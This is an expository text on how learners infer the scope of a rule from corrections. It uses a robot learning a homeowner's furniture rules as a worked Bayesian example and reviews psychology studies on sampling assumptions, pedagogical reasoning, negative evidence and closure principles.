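| Violators' share of the island | Model with equal priors | Adults | Children |
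|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults shifted in the direction the model predicted, but by much less. Seven- and eight-year-olds also shifted in that direction. They limited the rule to the violators' group on 17 of 51 usable trials when that group was small and on 8 of 45 when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so on 4 of 47 usable trials with a small group and 7 of 45 with a large one, although those who could state the rule in their own words showed some sensitivity to group size.

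The preference for inclusive rules that Partington and colleagues infer cannot fully explain the adults' judgments. If the percentages stand for the average person's degree of belief, the prior odds in favor of the inclusive rule would have to be about 240 to 1 when the violators' group is 20% of the island, 10 to 1 at 50% and 2 to 1 at 80%, so no single preference fits all three. A learner with no preference fits them well if the four violations together count as 0.62 of one independent draw, which gives 27%, 39% and 47%. The adults may therefore mainly have given the violations less weight than the size principle requires, perhaps because they doubted that the violators were a random sample.

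People probably also have some preference for inclusive rules. When the whole island belonged to one group, four violations from that group could not favor either the narrow or the inclusive rule, yet about 71% of adults still applied the rule to outsiders. Among the youngest children, 66% applied it to the other group even when the violators came from the 20% minority, whereas unbiased learners would do so at most 50% of the time.

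### Evidence that they often don't

Fernbach asked 41 Brown University students to compare two arguments that raccoons have some biological property. The first was based on lions having it, and the second on lions, tigers and house cats having it. Under strong sampling, three examples that are all cats suggest that only cats have the property, so the second argument should be weaker. Under weak sampling, it should be slightly stronger, because the tigers and house cats rule out the possibility that only lions have the property.

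Students in the strong-sampling group read that the facts came from random pages in a reference book's section on the relevant property. They preferred the single-cat argument 30% of the time and the three-cat argument 43% of the time. Students in the weak-sampling group, who read that the researcher had picked animals and then looked them up, preferred three cats 73% of the time. Those told nothing about sampling behaved as if it were weak, preferring three cats 66% of the time. The cover story therefore affected the answers, but even under explicit strong sampling most answers did not follow the size principle.

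Ransom, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Leaping to conclusions*, found a full reversal with 538 adults. Participants learned that grizzly bears produce a certain hormone, judged whether lions do, and then learned that black bears produce it too. Among those who believed earlier players had chosen the second fact to be helpful, confidence about lions fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those who had drawn the fact from a face-down deck of cards, it rose by 0.04. In the end, 37% of the first group and 78% of the second thought lions produce the hormone. The practice questions were consistent with what each group had been told about how facts were selected. In the random version, they included animals that lacked the property. Fernbach had left such animals out, and Ransom and colleagues think weak sampling is hard to believe without them.

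This does not quite answer Fernbach, because a helpful choice is different from a random draw, and Ransom and colleagues acknowledge that it may narrow people's conclusions further. Their results also suggest that people hold the assumption only partly. They used a mixed model,

P(x | h) = θ × 1/|h| + (1 − θ) × 1/|X|

where |X| is the number of all possible examples and θ is the probability that the example was strongly sampled. The best-fitting θ was 0.31 in the helpful condition and zero in the random one. In the mug example, even θ = 0.31 lowers the probability that the book is forbidden from 0.30 to 0.07 after one correction, so a robot does not have to be confident in strong sampling to narrow its conclusion a great deal.

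A second challenge is that the narrowing may depend on seeing the examples together. In a 2007 study by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, adults extended an invented word to other kinds of dog 76% of the time after learning it from one Dalmatian, but only 9% of the time after learning it from three, with all the pictures on the screen at once. Spencer and colleagues (2011) repeated the study in *Learning Words in Space and Time* and got 48% and 11%. When they showed the three pictures one after another, for a second each, the result reversed, with 31% after one example and 53% after three. Six pictures in a row should have narrowed the meaning even more, but people still chose the broader one 52% of the time. Spencer and colleagues argue that the narrowing comes from comparing pictures side by side, which draws attention to small details the pictures share. Corrections nearly always come one after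 another, so if this is right, repeated corrections may not narrow a person's idea of the rule at all.

In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 600 participants and traced the reversal to the order of the trials. In the sequential experiments, people had seen several examples before the trials with one, so they may have treated the single pepper as a fourth pepper. When the single-example trials came first, the narrowing was as strong with sequential pictures (1.24 to 1.43 standard deviations) as with simultaneous ones (1.10 to 1.27).

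Trial order cannot explain everything. The three-example trials came first in the sequential experiment, so no earlier trials could have influenced them, and people still chose the broader meaning 53% of the time. With the same order and all the pictures visible together, the figures were 17% and 11%. Lewis and Frank saw a similar increase and speculate that sequential pictures left people less certain. Participants in their other experiments may have narrowed the meaning because they had just seen a single example and noticed the contrast. Showing each person only one kind of trial would settle whether they did.

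The narrowing effect is harder to find when the examples are further apart in time. In *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings*, Wang, Gleitman and Trueswell had adults meet each word on several separate occasions. The adults showed little sign of learning the narrower meaning after three Dalmatians, and five did no better. This may be partly specific to words, since people expect a new noun to mean "dog" rather than "Dalmatian", and rules may have no such default level. Children in Wang and Trueswell's *Spotting Dalmatians* (2019) also kept to the broader meaning, but some of them switched to the narrower one when they heard "It's a kind of dog." A robot can store corrections from three different weeks and multiply their likelihoods as if they had come together, but a child who hears them weeks apart may learn more from a few extra words.

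## When the learner, not the teacher, supplied the example

Most corrections are weak samples, because the learner supplies the example by acting and the corrector only responds to it. A single objection therefore usually gives the learner no information about how broad the rule is, but earlier actions that the corrector did not object to can give some.

### How the size of the rule cancels out

Let r be the probability that the robot puts a wet mug on the oak table, and q the probability that the owner objects to a violation. If rule h forbids the mug, then

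P(mug, objection | h) = r × q

and if h allows the mug, the probability is zero. The robot doesn't know the owner's rule, so r is the same whichever rule is right. If the owner objects to all violations equally often, q is the same too. Both then appear in every term of Bayes' rule and cancel:

P(h | mug, objection) = r × q × P(h) / Σ r × q × P(h′) = P(h) / Σ P(h′)

The sums include only the rules that forbid the mug. N, M and B all forbid it, so their probabilities stay at their priors of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, whether the owner objects to every violation or to one in a hundred.

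The cancellation fails if q depends on the rule. Suppose owners with rule N feel strongly about it and object to 90% of violations, while owners with M object to 60% and owners with B to 30%. One objection then lowers the probability of B to 0.16. But people who want nothing on their furniture may well be the quickest to complain, and if we swap the rates for N and B, the same objection raises the probability of B to 0.43. Unless the robot knows something about how readily strict owners object, it has no reason to prefer either assumption.

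In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe a similar case, in which someone tests parts of a new toy at random. The tests give strong evidence about the parts that do something and none about the untested parts. Rules like M and B are different because they link actions, so the owner's reaction, or lack of reaction, to one book is evidence about other books.

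### What the owner let pass

Suppose the owner objects to half of all violations. Before the mug correction, the robot did four things that only B forbids, such as putting dry books on the table, and the owner watched and said nothing. Under N or M, those acts broke no rule, so the owner was certain to stay silent. Under B, the probability of staying silent all four times is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. B therefore falls from 0.30 to about 0.03, while N rises to 0.28 and M to 0.70. M is still two and a half times as probable as N, because neither rule forbids any of the four acts. These figures are hypothetical.

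To tell N from M, the robot needs to see the owner stay silent about something that M forbids and N allows. If the owner had also said nothing about a wet vase on the pine shelf, the probability of N would rise to 0.44 and that of M would fall to 0.54.

If the teacher stays silent k times about acts that only B forbids, B's weight is multiplied by (1 − q)ᵏ. The table shows the resulting probability of B, starting from 0.30.

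| Share of violations the owner objects to | 1 silence | 4 silences | 16 silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 0.18 | 0.03 | under 0.0001 |
| a quarter | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| a tenth | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

With the earlier threshold of 0.2, the robot puts a book down after one silence if the owner objects to half of all violations, after two if the owner objects to a quarter, and after six if the owner objects to a tenth.

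The owner's silence is most useful as evidence when it comes before the correction. Afterwards, a cautious robot stops putting books on the table, so the owner has no more chances to let one pass without objecting. A robot that deletes its records of uneventful days therefore loses its best evidence against the broad rule.

The owner may also find several things wrong and mention only one. Suppose the wet mug, the wet vase and a dry book are all in view, and the owner objects to one violation at random. An owner with rule N could pick only the mug, one with M could pick the mug or the vase, and one with B could pick any of the three. The likelihoods of picking the mug are therefore 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the posterior probabilities are 0.36 for N, 0.45 for M and 0.18 for B. The size principle still applies, but a rule's size is now the number of violations in the room instead of the number of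 actions it forbids.

### When silence misleads

If the owner was out of the house, silence was certain under every rule, so the robot should ignore it. A robot that wrongly assumed the owner was watching would lower B from 0.30 to 0.03 without any evidence.

A tired owner is harder to allow for because the silences come in runs. Suppose the owner is equally likely to be alert for the whole evening, objecting to half of all violations, or too tired to object to any. Four silences that evening then have a probability of about 0.53 under B, which lowers the probability of B only to 0.19. Even a hundred silences that evening would not lower it below about 0.18, because tiredness would explain all of them. One silence on each of four separate evenings would lower it to 0.12.

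A tolerant owner lets small things go without approving of them. They might object to every wet mug, because it leaves a ring, but to only one dry book in ten, even though the same rule forbids both. In that case, B is 0.22 after four silences about books. But the robot loses less by misreading this owner, because someone who barely minds the book probably suffers little from having it on the table.

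### Teachers' choices and learners' guesses

Psychologists have tested whether people care who chose the examples, using word meanings rather than prohibitions. In *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning* (2007), Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed adults and preschool children a set of unfamiliar objects and taught them a word such as "wug". Every learner got three labelled examples of the same narrow kind. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher picked one, and the learner picked two more and was told that they were also wugs.

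This second condition resembles a correction because the learner acts and someone who knows the rule responds, although here the response was "yes" instead of "no". As the model predicts, people limited the word to the narrow kind more often when the teacher chose the examples than when the learner did. Among the 14 adults, the difference was 1.49 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could have been negligible or very large.

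Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), repeated the experiment five times. The first attempt, online with 195 usable participants, found a difference of 0.17, which was not statistically reliable. The difference was larger when they added a picture of a teacher called Natalie (0.33), ran the experiment in person (0.45), and went back online with objects that varied less within each narrow kind (0.59). They then repeated that last version exactly, with a sample size fixed in advance and 347 usable participants, and found a difference of 0.71. Pooling all five with the original results for adults and children gave 0.53, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.78.

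The effect is therefore probably real but about a third of the size of the original adult estimate (0.53 rather than 1.49). An effect of 1.49 means that the odds of choosing the broader meaning over the narrower one were roughly 15 times as high when people had picked the examples themselves, and an effect of 0.53 means they were about 2.6 times as high. Lewis and Frank warn against crediting the rising results to the improved design, because the last two experiments used the same procedure and still differed by nearly as much as the first two.

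The analysis may understate the effect because Lewis and Frank excluded people who picked an object outside the narrow kind when it was their turn to guess. This removed 63 of the 500 participants in the last experiment. Those 63 were probably the people most open to a broad meaning, and all of them came from the condition in which the model predicts broad answers.

### Partly strong, partly weak

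If people only partly distinguish between a teacher's choice and their own, a model needs an assumption between strong and weak sampling. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) introduced the mixed model that Ransom and colleagues fitted to their participants. It gives the example of someone who wants to know how strong beer is and tries two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at about 4.6% alcohol. Four independent draws would suggest that nearly all beer is about that strong. But two of these are the same beer, and all are Australian brands that similar pubs serve, so they are worth only one or two independent draws, and the drinker should not be very surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

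If θ, the probability that an example was drawn from the rule, is 0.1, the likelihood of the mug is 0.1/|h| + 0.9/100. This is 0.059 for N, 0.019 for M and 0.011 for B.

| θ | N | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak sampling) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 1 (strong sampling) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A 10% suspicion that the owner picked the mug thus produces more than half of the full effect of strong sampling. A 4% suspicion is enough to bring B below 0.2, so the robot puts the book down. The effect compounds across examples, and after three such mugs, the probability that the rule forbids the wet vase falls to about 0.09. Navarro and colleagues show that with enough examples, any θ above zero leads to the same conclusions as strong sampling.

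Small values of θ have such large effects because the formula gives the mug only a 1 in 100 chance of turning up without being picked, whereas an owner with rule N who was picking examples would pick it half the time. A robot can improve on this by replacing the 1 in 100 with how often it actually performs the act. If it spends a quarter of its time putting that mug on that table, the second term becomes 0.9/4, and B falls only to 0.28, because the more routine an act is, the less reason there is to think that anyone selected it.

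People differ widely in how they treat examples. Navarro and colleagues gave 22 students problems such as guessing the temperatures at which a bacterium can survive, and added observations in two steps. On average, each step made the students only 2.3 percentage points less willing to generalize. On the bacterium problem, the best-fitting θ was 0.02 for one student and 0.47 for another. Because their priors also differed, these two students gave similar answers after three observations, but their answers diverged as more arrived. On a problem about an animal's foraging hours, some students' answers fitted pure strong sampling.

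In a second experiment, 20 people imagined themselves as explorers. Some read that a local guide had given them good fruit, which implies strong sampling. The others read that they had gathered fruit more or less at random. The story made no difference to θ. Only eight people read the guide story, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Navarro and colleagues also suspect that the stories were too subtle. Xu and Tenenbaum's participants chose examples themselves, which is much harder to overlook than a detail in a story.

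### Working out how the examples came about

Sometimes the examples themselves show whether someone selected them. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010), an experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow ones, squeezed each to make it squeak, and then handed an infant of about 15 months a yellow ball that didn't squeak. Infants who expected it to squeak would try squeezing it.

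Let β be the share of blue balls in the box, n the number of balls the experimenter took, and α the probability that she was picking only squeaky ones. If all the balls squeak, the chance of drawing nothing but blue is βⁿ whether or not she is being selective. If only the blue ones squeak, the chance is still βⁿ when she reaches in at random, but it is 1 when she is selective. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore

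L = βⁿ / (α + (1 − α)βⁿ)

and a low L is evidence that yellow balls don't squeak. The table uses α = 0.5, except in the last row, where the experimenter turned the box upside down and let three balls fall out, so that α is zero.

| What the infant saw | L | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| three blue balls from a mostly blue box | 0.59 | 80% |
| one blue ball from a mostly yellow box | 0.40 | 82% |
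| two blue balls from a mostly yellow box | 0.12 | 47% |
| three blue balls from a mostly yellow box | 0.03 | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| three blue balls shaken from a mostly yellow box | 1.00 | 76% |

The shaken box is the closest case to a correction, because the experimenter did not choose which balls came out. Infants generalized broadly from the three balls that fell out, but narrowly when she reached in and took out the same three.

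Each group had only about 15 to 17 infants. The results also don't show that infants work out the sampling process for themselves, because a model that assumes selective picking from the start (α = 1) fits almost as well, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.97. Infants may expect people to choose things on purpose unless they see otherwise. The fit is also less impressive because the model includes only a few possible rules and ways of sampling. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, count more than 7,560 reasonable alternatives with different sets of hypotheses. However, whichever model is right, the infants' behavior differed between reaching in and shaking the box.

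The same reasoning applies to an owner who objects several times. Suppose a quarter of the things the robot leaves on the furniture are wet mugs on the oak table, and the owner's first three objections are all about those mugs. An owner with rule B who objected to violations at random would pick the mugs all three times with probability 1 in 64, while an owner with rule N would always pick them. The objections are evidence for N because the owner didn't object to any of the other things.

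### Cases that had no chance to appear

Those missing objections are informative only if the robot did something the owner could have objected to. *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019) studied whether people consider why a kind of case is missing. In one experiment, 225 adults learned about a planet where a robot had collected small rocks, all of which contained a substance called plaxium. Some read that the robot's claw was too small for larger rocks, and others that a camera sensitive to plaxium had picked out the rocks. The absence of large rocks suggests that they contain no plaxium if the camera selected the sample, but not if the claw was too small to collect them.

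Both groups gave similar answers after two rocks, but after six and twelve rocks the camera group was clearly less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium. Lawson and Kalish had earlier found the same kind of difference in two experiments with 126 adults (*Sample selection and inductive generalization*, 2009).

Both ways of selecting cases can occur with corrections. Suppose someone deletes everything from the household's records except the complaints and gives them to a new robot. Like the camera's rocks, each entry is there because it has the property in question. The probability that a given entry concerns the mug is

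P(mug | complaint, h) = r(mug) / Σ r(y)

where r is how often the old robot did each thing and the sum covers every action y that h forbids. If the old robot did all 100 actions equally often, this comes to 1/2 for N, 1/10 for M and 1/50 for B, exactly as under strong sampling. Corrections that were weak samples when the owner made them become strong ones once someone has thrown away the silences.

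However, if the old robot only ever put wet mugs on the oak table, every complaint would be about those mugs under all three rules. As in the claw example, the log would contain no information about size. A robot with the full record should use the actions that drew no complaint as direct evidence and leave out the size principle, since using both would count the same evidence twice.

People also have trouble allowing for the possibility that cases are missing from a sample simply because they are rare. A robot that seldom handles books should infer little from a lack of complaints about books. Hayes and colleagues tested 789 adults on an equivalent problem, in which some learned that the planet had only about one large rock for every six small ones. The absence of large rocks from the camera's sample should then have counted for less, but the difference between camera and claw stayed about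 the same, as it did in three similar experiments. It shrank for the largest rocks only when there were about 25 small rocks for every large one and an extra screen showed the two kinds side by side.

A teacher's explicit approval can replace the evidence that a learner would otherwise get from not being corrected. In another experiment, 100 students saw 20 small birds with plaxium in their blood, and half of the students then saw five other animals without it. Seeing these animals made a large difference to students who thought the researchers had sampled only small birds, but little difference to those who thought the researchers had sampled only animals with plaxium, presumably because they had already inferred that other animals lacked it. In the same way, "Books are fine there" should matter most to a robot that has never put a book on the table.

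### Finding out later

A learner may discover only later how its examples were collected. The new robot might generalize narrowly from the log and then find out that the old robot carried only mugs. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, tested whether people can revise their conclusions in such a case. In their largest experiment, 560 adults saw twelve small birds with plaxium and read either that the collecting robot could pick up only small birds or that it picked up only animals with plaxium. Some then learned that there had been a mix-up and that the other robot had collected the birds.

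The first explanation had almost no lasting effect on people's ratings. Participants rated on a ten-point scale how likely various animals were to have plaxium. People who switched to the plaxium-only robot averaged 4.70, against 4.65 for those who had believed in it all along. People who switched to the small-birds-only robot averaged 5.53, against 5.39. Half the participants had not known about the second robot until the mix-up, and this made no difference either.

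Keith Ransom and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations had much less effect when they came after the sample. They used unfamiliar categories, such as rocks from an invented planet, and Hayes and colleagues think the familiar animals in their own study made the sample easier to reinterpret. Hayes and colleagues' participants also waited only briefly between the two explanations, and the instructions asked them to disregard their earlier conclusions. Someone who learns months later why a parent or employer objected to something may find it harder to revise what they concluded from the objection.

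A robot can revise its conclusions in this way only if it has stored the act, the objection and who chose the example. It can then replace the strong-sampling likelihoods with equal ones and return to 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. It can't recalculate these values if it stored only "no wet mugs on the oak table".

Hayes and colleagues note that their participants looked at samples someone else had collected, and that other studies have found people adjust poorly for biases in samples they chose themselves. A corrected learner has usually chosen its own sample. If the robot stops putting books on the table after the remark about the mug, months may go by without a complaint about books. The robot could easily conclude that the owner doesn't mind books on the table, when there have been none to object to.

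## The corrector as a cooperative teacher

Under strong sampling, the owner draws a forbidden action at random. An owner who could object to any forbidden action would teach better by picking one that made the rule clear. Pedagogical sampling assumes that the teacher chose the example to make the learner believe the right rule.

### Two definitions that depend on each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, express the assumption in two equations. The first describes the teacher, who wants to convey rule h and has to pick an example d:

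P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The more strongly an example would lead the learner to the right rule, the more often the teacher picks it. The symbol ∝ means that the values still have to be rescaled so that they add up to one over all the examples the teacher could give. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses in this way:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

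The exponent α sets how selective the teacher is. When α is 0, the teacher ignores the learner and picks any example that fits the rule, which for the mug is the same as strong sampling. As α grows, the teacher picks the best example more often. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so the teacher is twice as likely to pick an example that would make the learner twice as confident in the right rule.

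Each equation depends on the other's result. One way to solve them is to start with a simple guess about how examples arise, work out what the learner would conclude, use that to work out what the teacher would choose, and repeat until nothing changes. The equations can have more than one solution, and the starting guess determines which one this procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues start from weak sampling when examples can fall outside the category as well as inside it, and from strong sampling otherwise. They don't claim that people mentally go through these steps.

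### One round for the mug

Suppose the owner can object to any action the rule forbids, and the robot starts as a weak-sampling learner. An objection then eliminates every rule that allows the act, and the remaining rules keep their relative prior probabilities.

| Act the owner could object to | Number of such acts | N | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet mug on the oak table | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
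| other wet things on bare wood | 8 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| other things on the furniture | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability that a teacher with a given rule would pick the mug is the mug's value for that rule divided by the total for all the acts the rule forbids. For N this is 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. For M it is 0.5/(2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.625), or about 0.083. For B it is 0.3/(2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.375 + 40 × 1), or about 0.007. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives posteriors of about 0.70 for N, 0.29 for M and 0.01 for B.

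Strong sampling gave 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, so the teaching assumption narrows the robot's conclusion further. B's probability falls the most because an owner who meant B would usually have objected to something like a dry book. Only B forbids that, so the objection would have shown the robot that the owner meant B.

A more selective teacher strengthens the effect. The table gives the posteriors after one round.

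| α | N | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| very large | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Further rounds also raise the probability of N. With α at 1, it rises to 0.85 after the second round and 0.92 after the third, and it approaches 1 as the rounds continue. The examples eventually work like a code, in which a wet mug on the oak means N, a wet vase on the pine means M and a dry book means B. This is very efficient if the owner uses the same code. But if the owner's rule is M and a wet mug just happened to be in front of them, the robot under-generalizes and is certain that it is right.

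Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could estimate α for a particular person from the examples that person gives. A robot could start with α near zero for a new owner and raise it only if the owner's examples turned out to be well chosen.

### Do people teach and learn this way?

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it, and a learner guesses the rectangle from those points. Eighteen students played the teacher. After adjusting for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners, and 97% of their outside points were close to the edge. If the rectangle stands for the forbidden actions, the corner points are objections to acts that are only just forbidden, and the outside points are approvals of acts that are only just allowed.

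Learners who believed a teacher had picked two points inside a rectangle drew rectangles with those points near the corners. Another 29 students chose two points themselves and were then told whether each was inside, and their rectangles showed no such pattern. Like most corrected learners, they had supplied the examples themselves, so they were right not to infer anything from the points' locations.

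The learners' results were less consistent when one point was inside and the other outside. The students who had already played the teacher still placed the inside point towards a corner, but the 26 who had not did the opposite. Shafto and colleagues think that the reasoning may be demanding and that people who have taught can remember what they chose instead of working it out. This suggests that a person hearing a correction for the first time may not make the full inference.

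Strong sampling also predicts fairly tight rectangles, so these results don't clearly separate it from teaching, but a second experiment does. Eighty-four people saw three "widgets", which were boxes containing lines of different lengths, and judged whether other lengths could be widgets. Those who heard that the three had been selected by a teacher generalized less widely than those who heard that they were a random sample of widgets. Strong sampling predicts no difference, because the examples come from the category in both cases.

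Teaching may also lead a learner to generalize more broadly. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that eye contact, the child's name and similar signals lead infants to expect information about kinds of things rather than about one object. Shafto and colleagues treat this as a change in the prior, which can be combined with their likelihood. For example, suppose the owner's teacherly tone led the robot to cut the prior of N from 0.20 to 0.05 and add the difference to B. One round would then give 0.32 for N, 0.62 for M and 0.06 for B, and the probability that the wet vase is forbidden would be 0.68 instead of 0.30. So the learner needs to know both that someone is teaching and whether they are likely to be teaching something general.

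### When the owner has a choice

An owner who is simply reacting to one wet mug has no other example to choose, so the posterior stays equal to the prior, no matter how helpful the owner is.

The owner has a choice when several things are wrong at once. In the earlier case with a wet mug, a wet vase and a dry book in view, B had a probability of 0.18 after an owner who mentioned one violation at random picked the mug. If the owner picked the mug in order to teach, one round of the model gives 0.42 for N, 0.47 for M and 0.11 for B. The robot narrows its conclusion much less than when the owner could choose from every forbidden action, because the owner had only two other things to object to.

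Owners can also choose when to speak. Suppose the robot puts down a dry book and then a wet mug, and the owner is willing to interrupt only once. An owner with rule B could have spoken about the book, and would have waited for the mug with a probability of only about 0.23. If the owner speaks at the mug, the probability of B falls from 0.30 to 0.09. But people often speak because something is about to get damaged, rather than because they were waiting for a good teaching example. If the owner shouts as water spreads across the oak, the robot should not treat the timing as evidence against B, although the silence about the book is still some evidence against it.

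The owner can also choose how to word the correction, which the next section covers, or add a second example as a contrast. An owner who says "Not there, put it on the steel counter" shows the robot one wrong place and one acceptable place.

### What a contrast adds

Learning that something lacks a property usually makes people less willing to think that other things have it, but there are exceptions. In 2011, Daniel Heussen and colleagues told people that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain. People were more convinced that Bach's music does too if they also heard that Metallica's does not.

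*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) investigated why this happens. In the first experiment, 175 psychology students read short stories on topics such as music, fruit and ships. Some stories gave only one positive fact, such as the one about Mozart. Others added either a close contrast (Metallica's music does not elicit alpha waves) or a distant one (the sound of a falling rock does not). The students wrote down a rule to explain the facts, then rated how likely other items were to have the property.

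The close contrast did not raise ratings for items like Bach, so the experiment did not reproduce the earlier finding. Those ratings already averaged 72% and perhaps had little room to rise. The distant contrast, however, raised ratings for items like Nirvana from 35% to 54% across the topics. In other words, people became more willing to believe that rock music elicits alpha waves after learning that a falling rock does not.

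The students' written rules help explain this. The sound of a falling rock rules out "all sounds", but it should not by itself make "all music" more plausible relative to "classical music". Yet the students shifted towards the broadest rule that still fit. Voorspoels and colleagues estimate that the distant contrast moved about 25% of the belief in narrower rules to the broadest remaining one, with a plausible range of 2% to 51%. Students who wrote a rule like "all music" after the distant contrast gave items like Nirvana an average of 73%, while those who wrote a rule like "classical music" gave them 24%.

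The second experiment repeated the test on 79 students, using only animals. After learning that dogs have a property, students were more willing to extend it to donkeys if they also learned that magpies lack it. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment (0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.55), probably because ratings for animals like donkeys already averaged 56% without the contrast. Rules covering the whole category, such as all mammals, outnumbered narrower ones by about two to one without the contrast and six to one with it.

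In their third experiment, Voorspoels and colleagues varied the source of the second, contrasting fact. They told some of their 200 online participants that people in an earlier experiment had judged this fact helpful. The others drew it from 49 face-down cards, all with the same fact on them. Learning that a waterfall does not elicit alpha waves raised ratings for Nirvana and similar items by 0.41 standard deviations in the helpful group. In the card group, the difference was 0.07, and the analysis favored no effect by seven to one. The two groups also saw different practice and filler questions, chosen to make each story believable, so the story alone may not account for the whole difference between the groups.

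The explanation is the same as for the mug. A helpful person who meant "classical music" would have mentioned Metallica, which marks the edge of that category. Someone who mentions a waterfall instead probably means all music.

"Put it on the steel counter" can work in the same way. Suppose the only other places for the mug are the pine shelf and the steel counter, and the robot counts both as furniture. N allows both places, M allows only the counter, and B allows neither. The contrast therefore rules out B, leaving N and M. The table compares the probability that the wet vase is forbidden on the pine shelf with the probability that Nirvana has the property, derived from the simulation by Voorspoels and colleagues. The helpful row in both columns uses one round of the teaching model, starting from strong sampling.

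| How the second fact came about | Nirvana has the property | Wet vase forbidden on pine |
|---|---|---|
| no second fact | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| a random item, then labelled | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| a random item among those that lack the property | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| a helpful person's choice | 0.70 | 0.95 |

In the mug example, a place "lacks the property" if the owner allows the mug there. A helpful owner with rule N could have said "Put it on the pine shelf", which would have shown that other bare wood is fine. Because the owner chose the counter instead, the robot should be more confident that all bare wood is off limits.

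That conclusion depends on why the owner mentioned the counter. If it was just the nearest clear surface, the second row applies, and the contrast makes the robot slightly less careful with the vase instead of more. The conclusion also depends on whether the robot considers a kitchen counter furniture. If it doesn't, B remains possible, and the helpful contrast raises the probability that the dry book is forbidden from 0.30 to 0.37.

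Young children also consider how someone chose a contrasting example. Lawson, Sipone and Harris (2023), in *Accentuate the negative*, told 97 children aged three to five that, for example, hawks have "omat bones" and donkeys do not, then asked whether seagulls have them. Children said yes 70% of the time when the experimenter had picked the pictures to teach them about animals, and 52% when she had taken the pictures from a box without looking. When donkeys had omat bones too, how she chose the pictures made no reliable difference.

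The contrast could also be implicit, as when children heard that donkeys have "ulnar bones" instead. Five-year-olds generalized about as readily from these contrasts as from explicit ones, but three- and four-year-olds generalized less. Children that young may therefore learn less from hearing where mugs go than from hearing that a place is not off limits.

### Are unmentioned actions allowed?

The owner will never mention most of the robot's possible actions. A closure principle settles whether such actions are allowed. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes two: the natural liberty principle, which permits anything not explicitly forbidden, and the residual prohibition principle, which forbids anything not explicitly permitted.

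The teaching model predicts that learners will decide whether an unmentioned action is allowed according to the kind of rule they hear. A teacher who lists prohibitions would have included the action if it were forbidden, so its absence suggests that it is allowed. By the same reasoning, an action missing from a list of permissions is probably forbidden. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) found this pattern in several experiments.

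Stegall and colleagues replicated it with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice. Half learned that mice must not visit the red barn or the yellow barn, and the other half learned that mice may visit both. Everyone then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 5.74 after two prohibitions and 1.93 after two permissions.

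These are very large effects, but readers of the story were also told that the rule book had only two rules. A reader who knows that the list of prohibitions is complete barely needs a theory of teaching to conclude that the green barn is allowed. A robot told "Don't do that" doesn't know whether other things are prohibited too, so how far it should lower B depends, again, on how likely the owner was to mention dry books.

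Some participants reasoned about what a teacher would have said. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, quote one who assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that." Their results also suggest that the two principles are not equally strong. In two of their experiments, people who had learned prohibitions reliably inferred natural liberty, while the answers of those who had learned permissions did not differ from chance. People who had learned one rule of each kind tended to infer liberty. *Unspoken Rules* reports the same tendency and adds that people are less inclined to infer liberty when the new action might cause harm. A robot that has been corrected only about wet mugs should therefore be slower to assume that it may put a hot pan on the lacquer.

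Stegall and colleagues tested 103 children aged four to six with simpler wording. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said the green barn was okay. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Older children were more likely than younger ones to infer from prohibitions that anything not forbidden was allowed. The sample was still short of the planned 120 children, so the results by age are provisional.

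Children and adults differed most after hearing obligations. When the rules said that mice have to visit the red and yellow barns, 23 of 33 children concluded that the green barn was not okay. Forty adults who read similar rules rated its permissibility 4.02 on average, which was not reliably above the middle of the scale. However, they tended to deny that it was forbidden.

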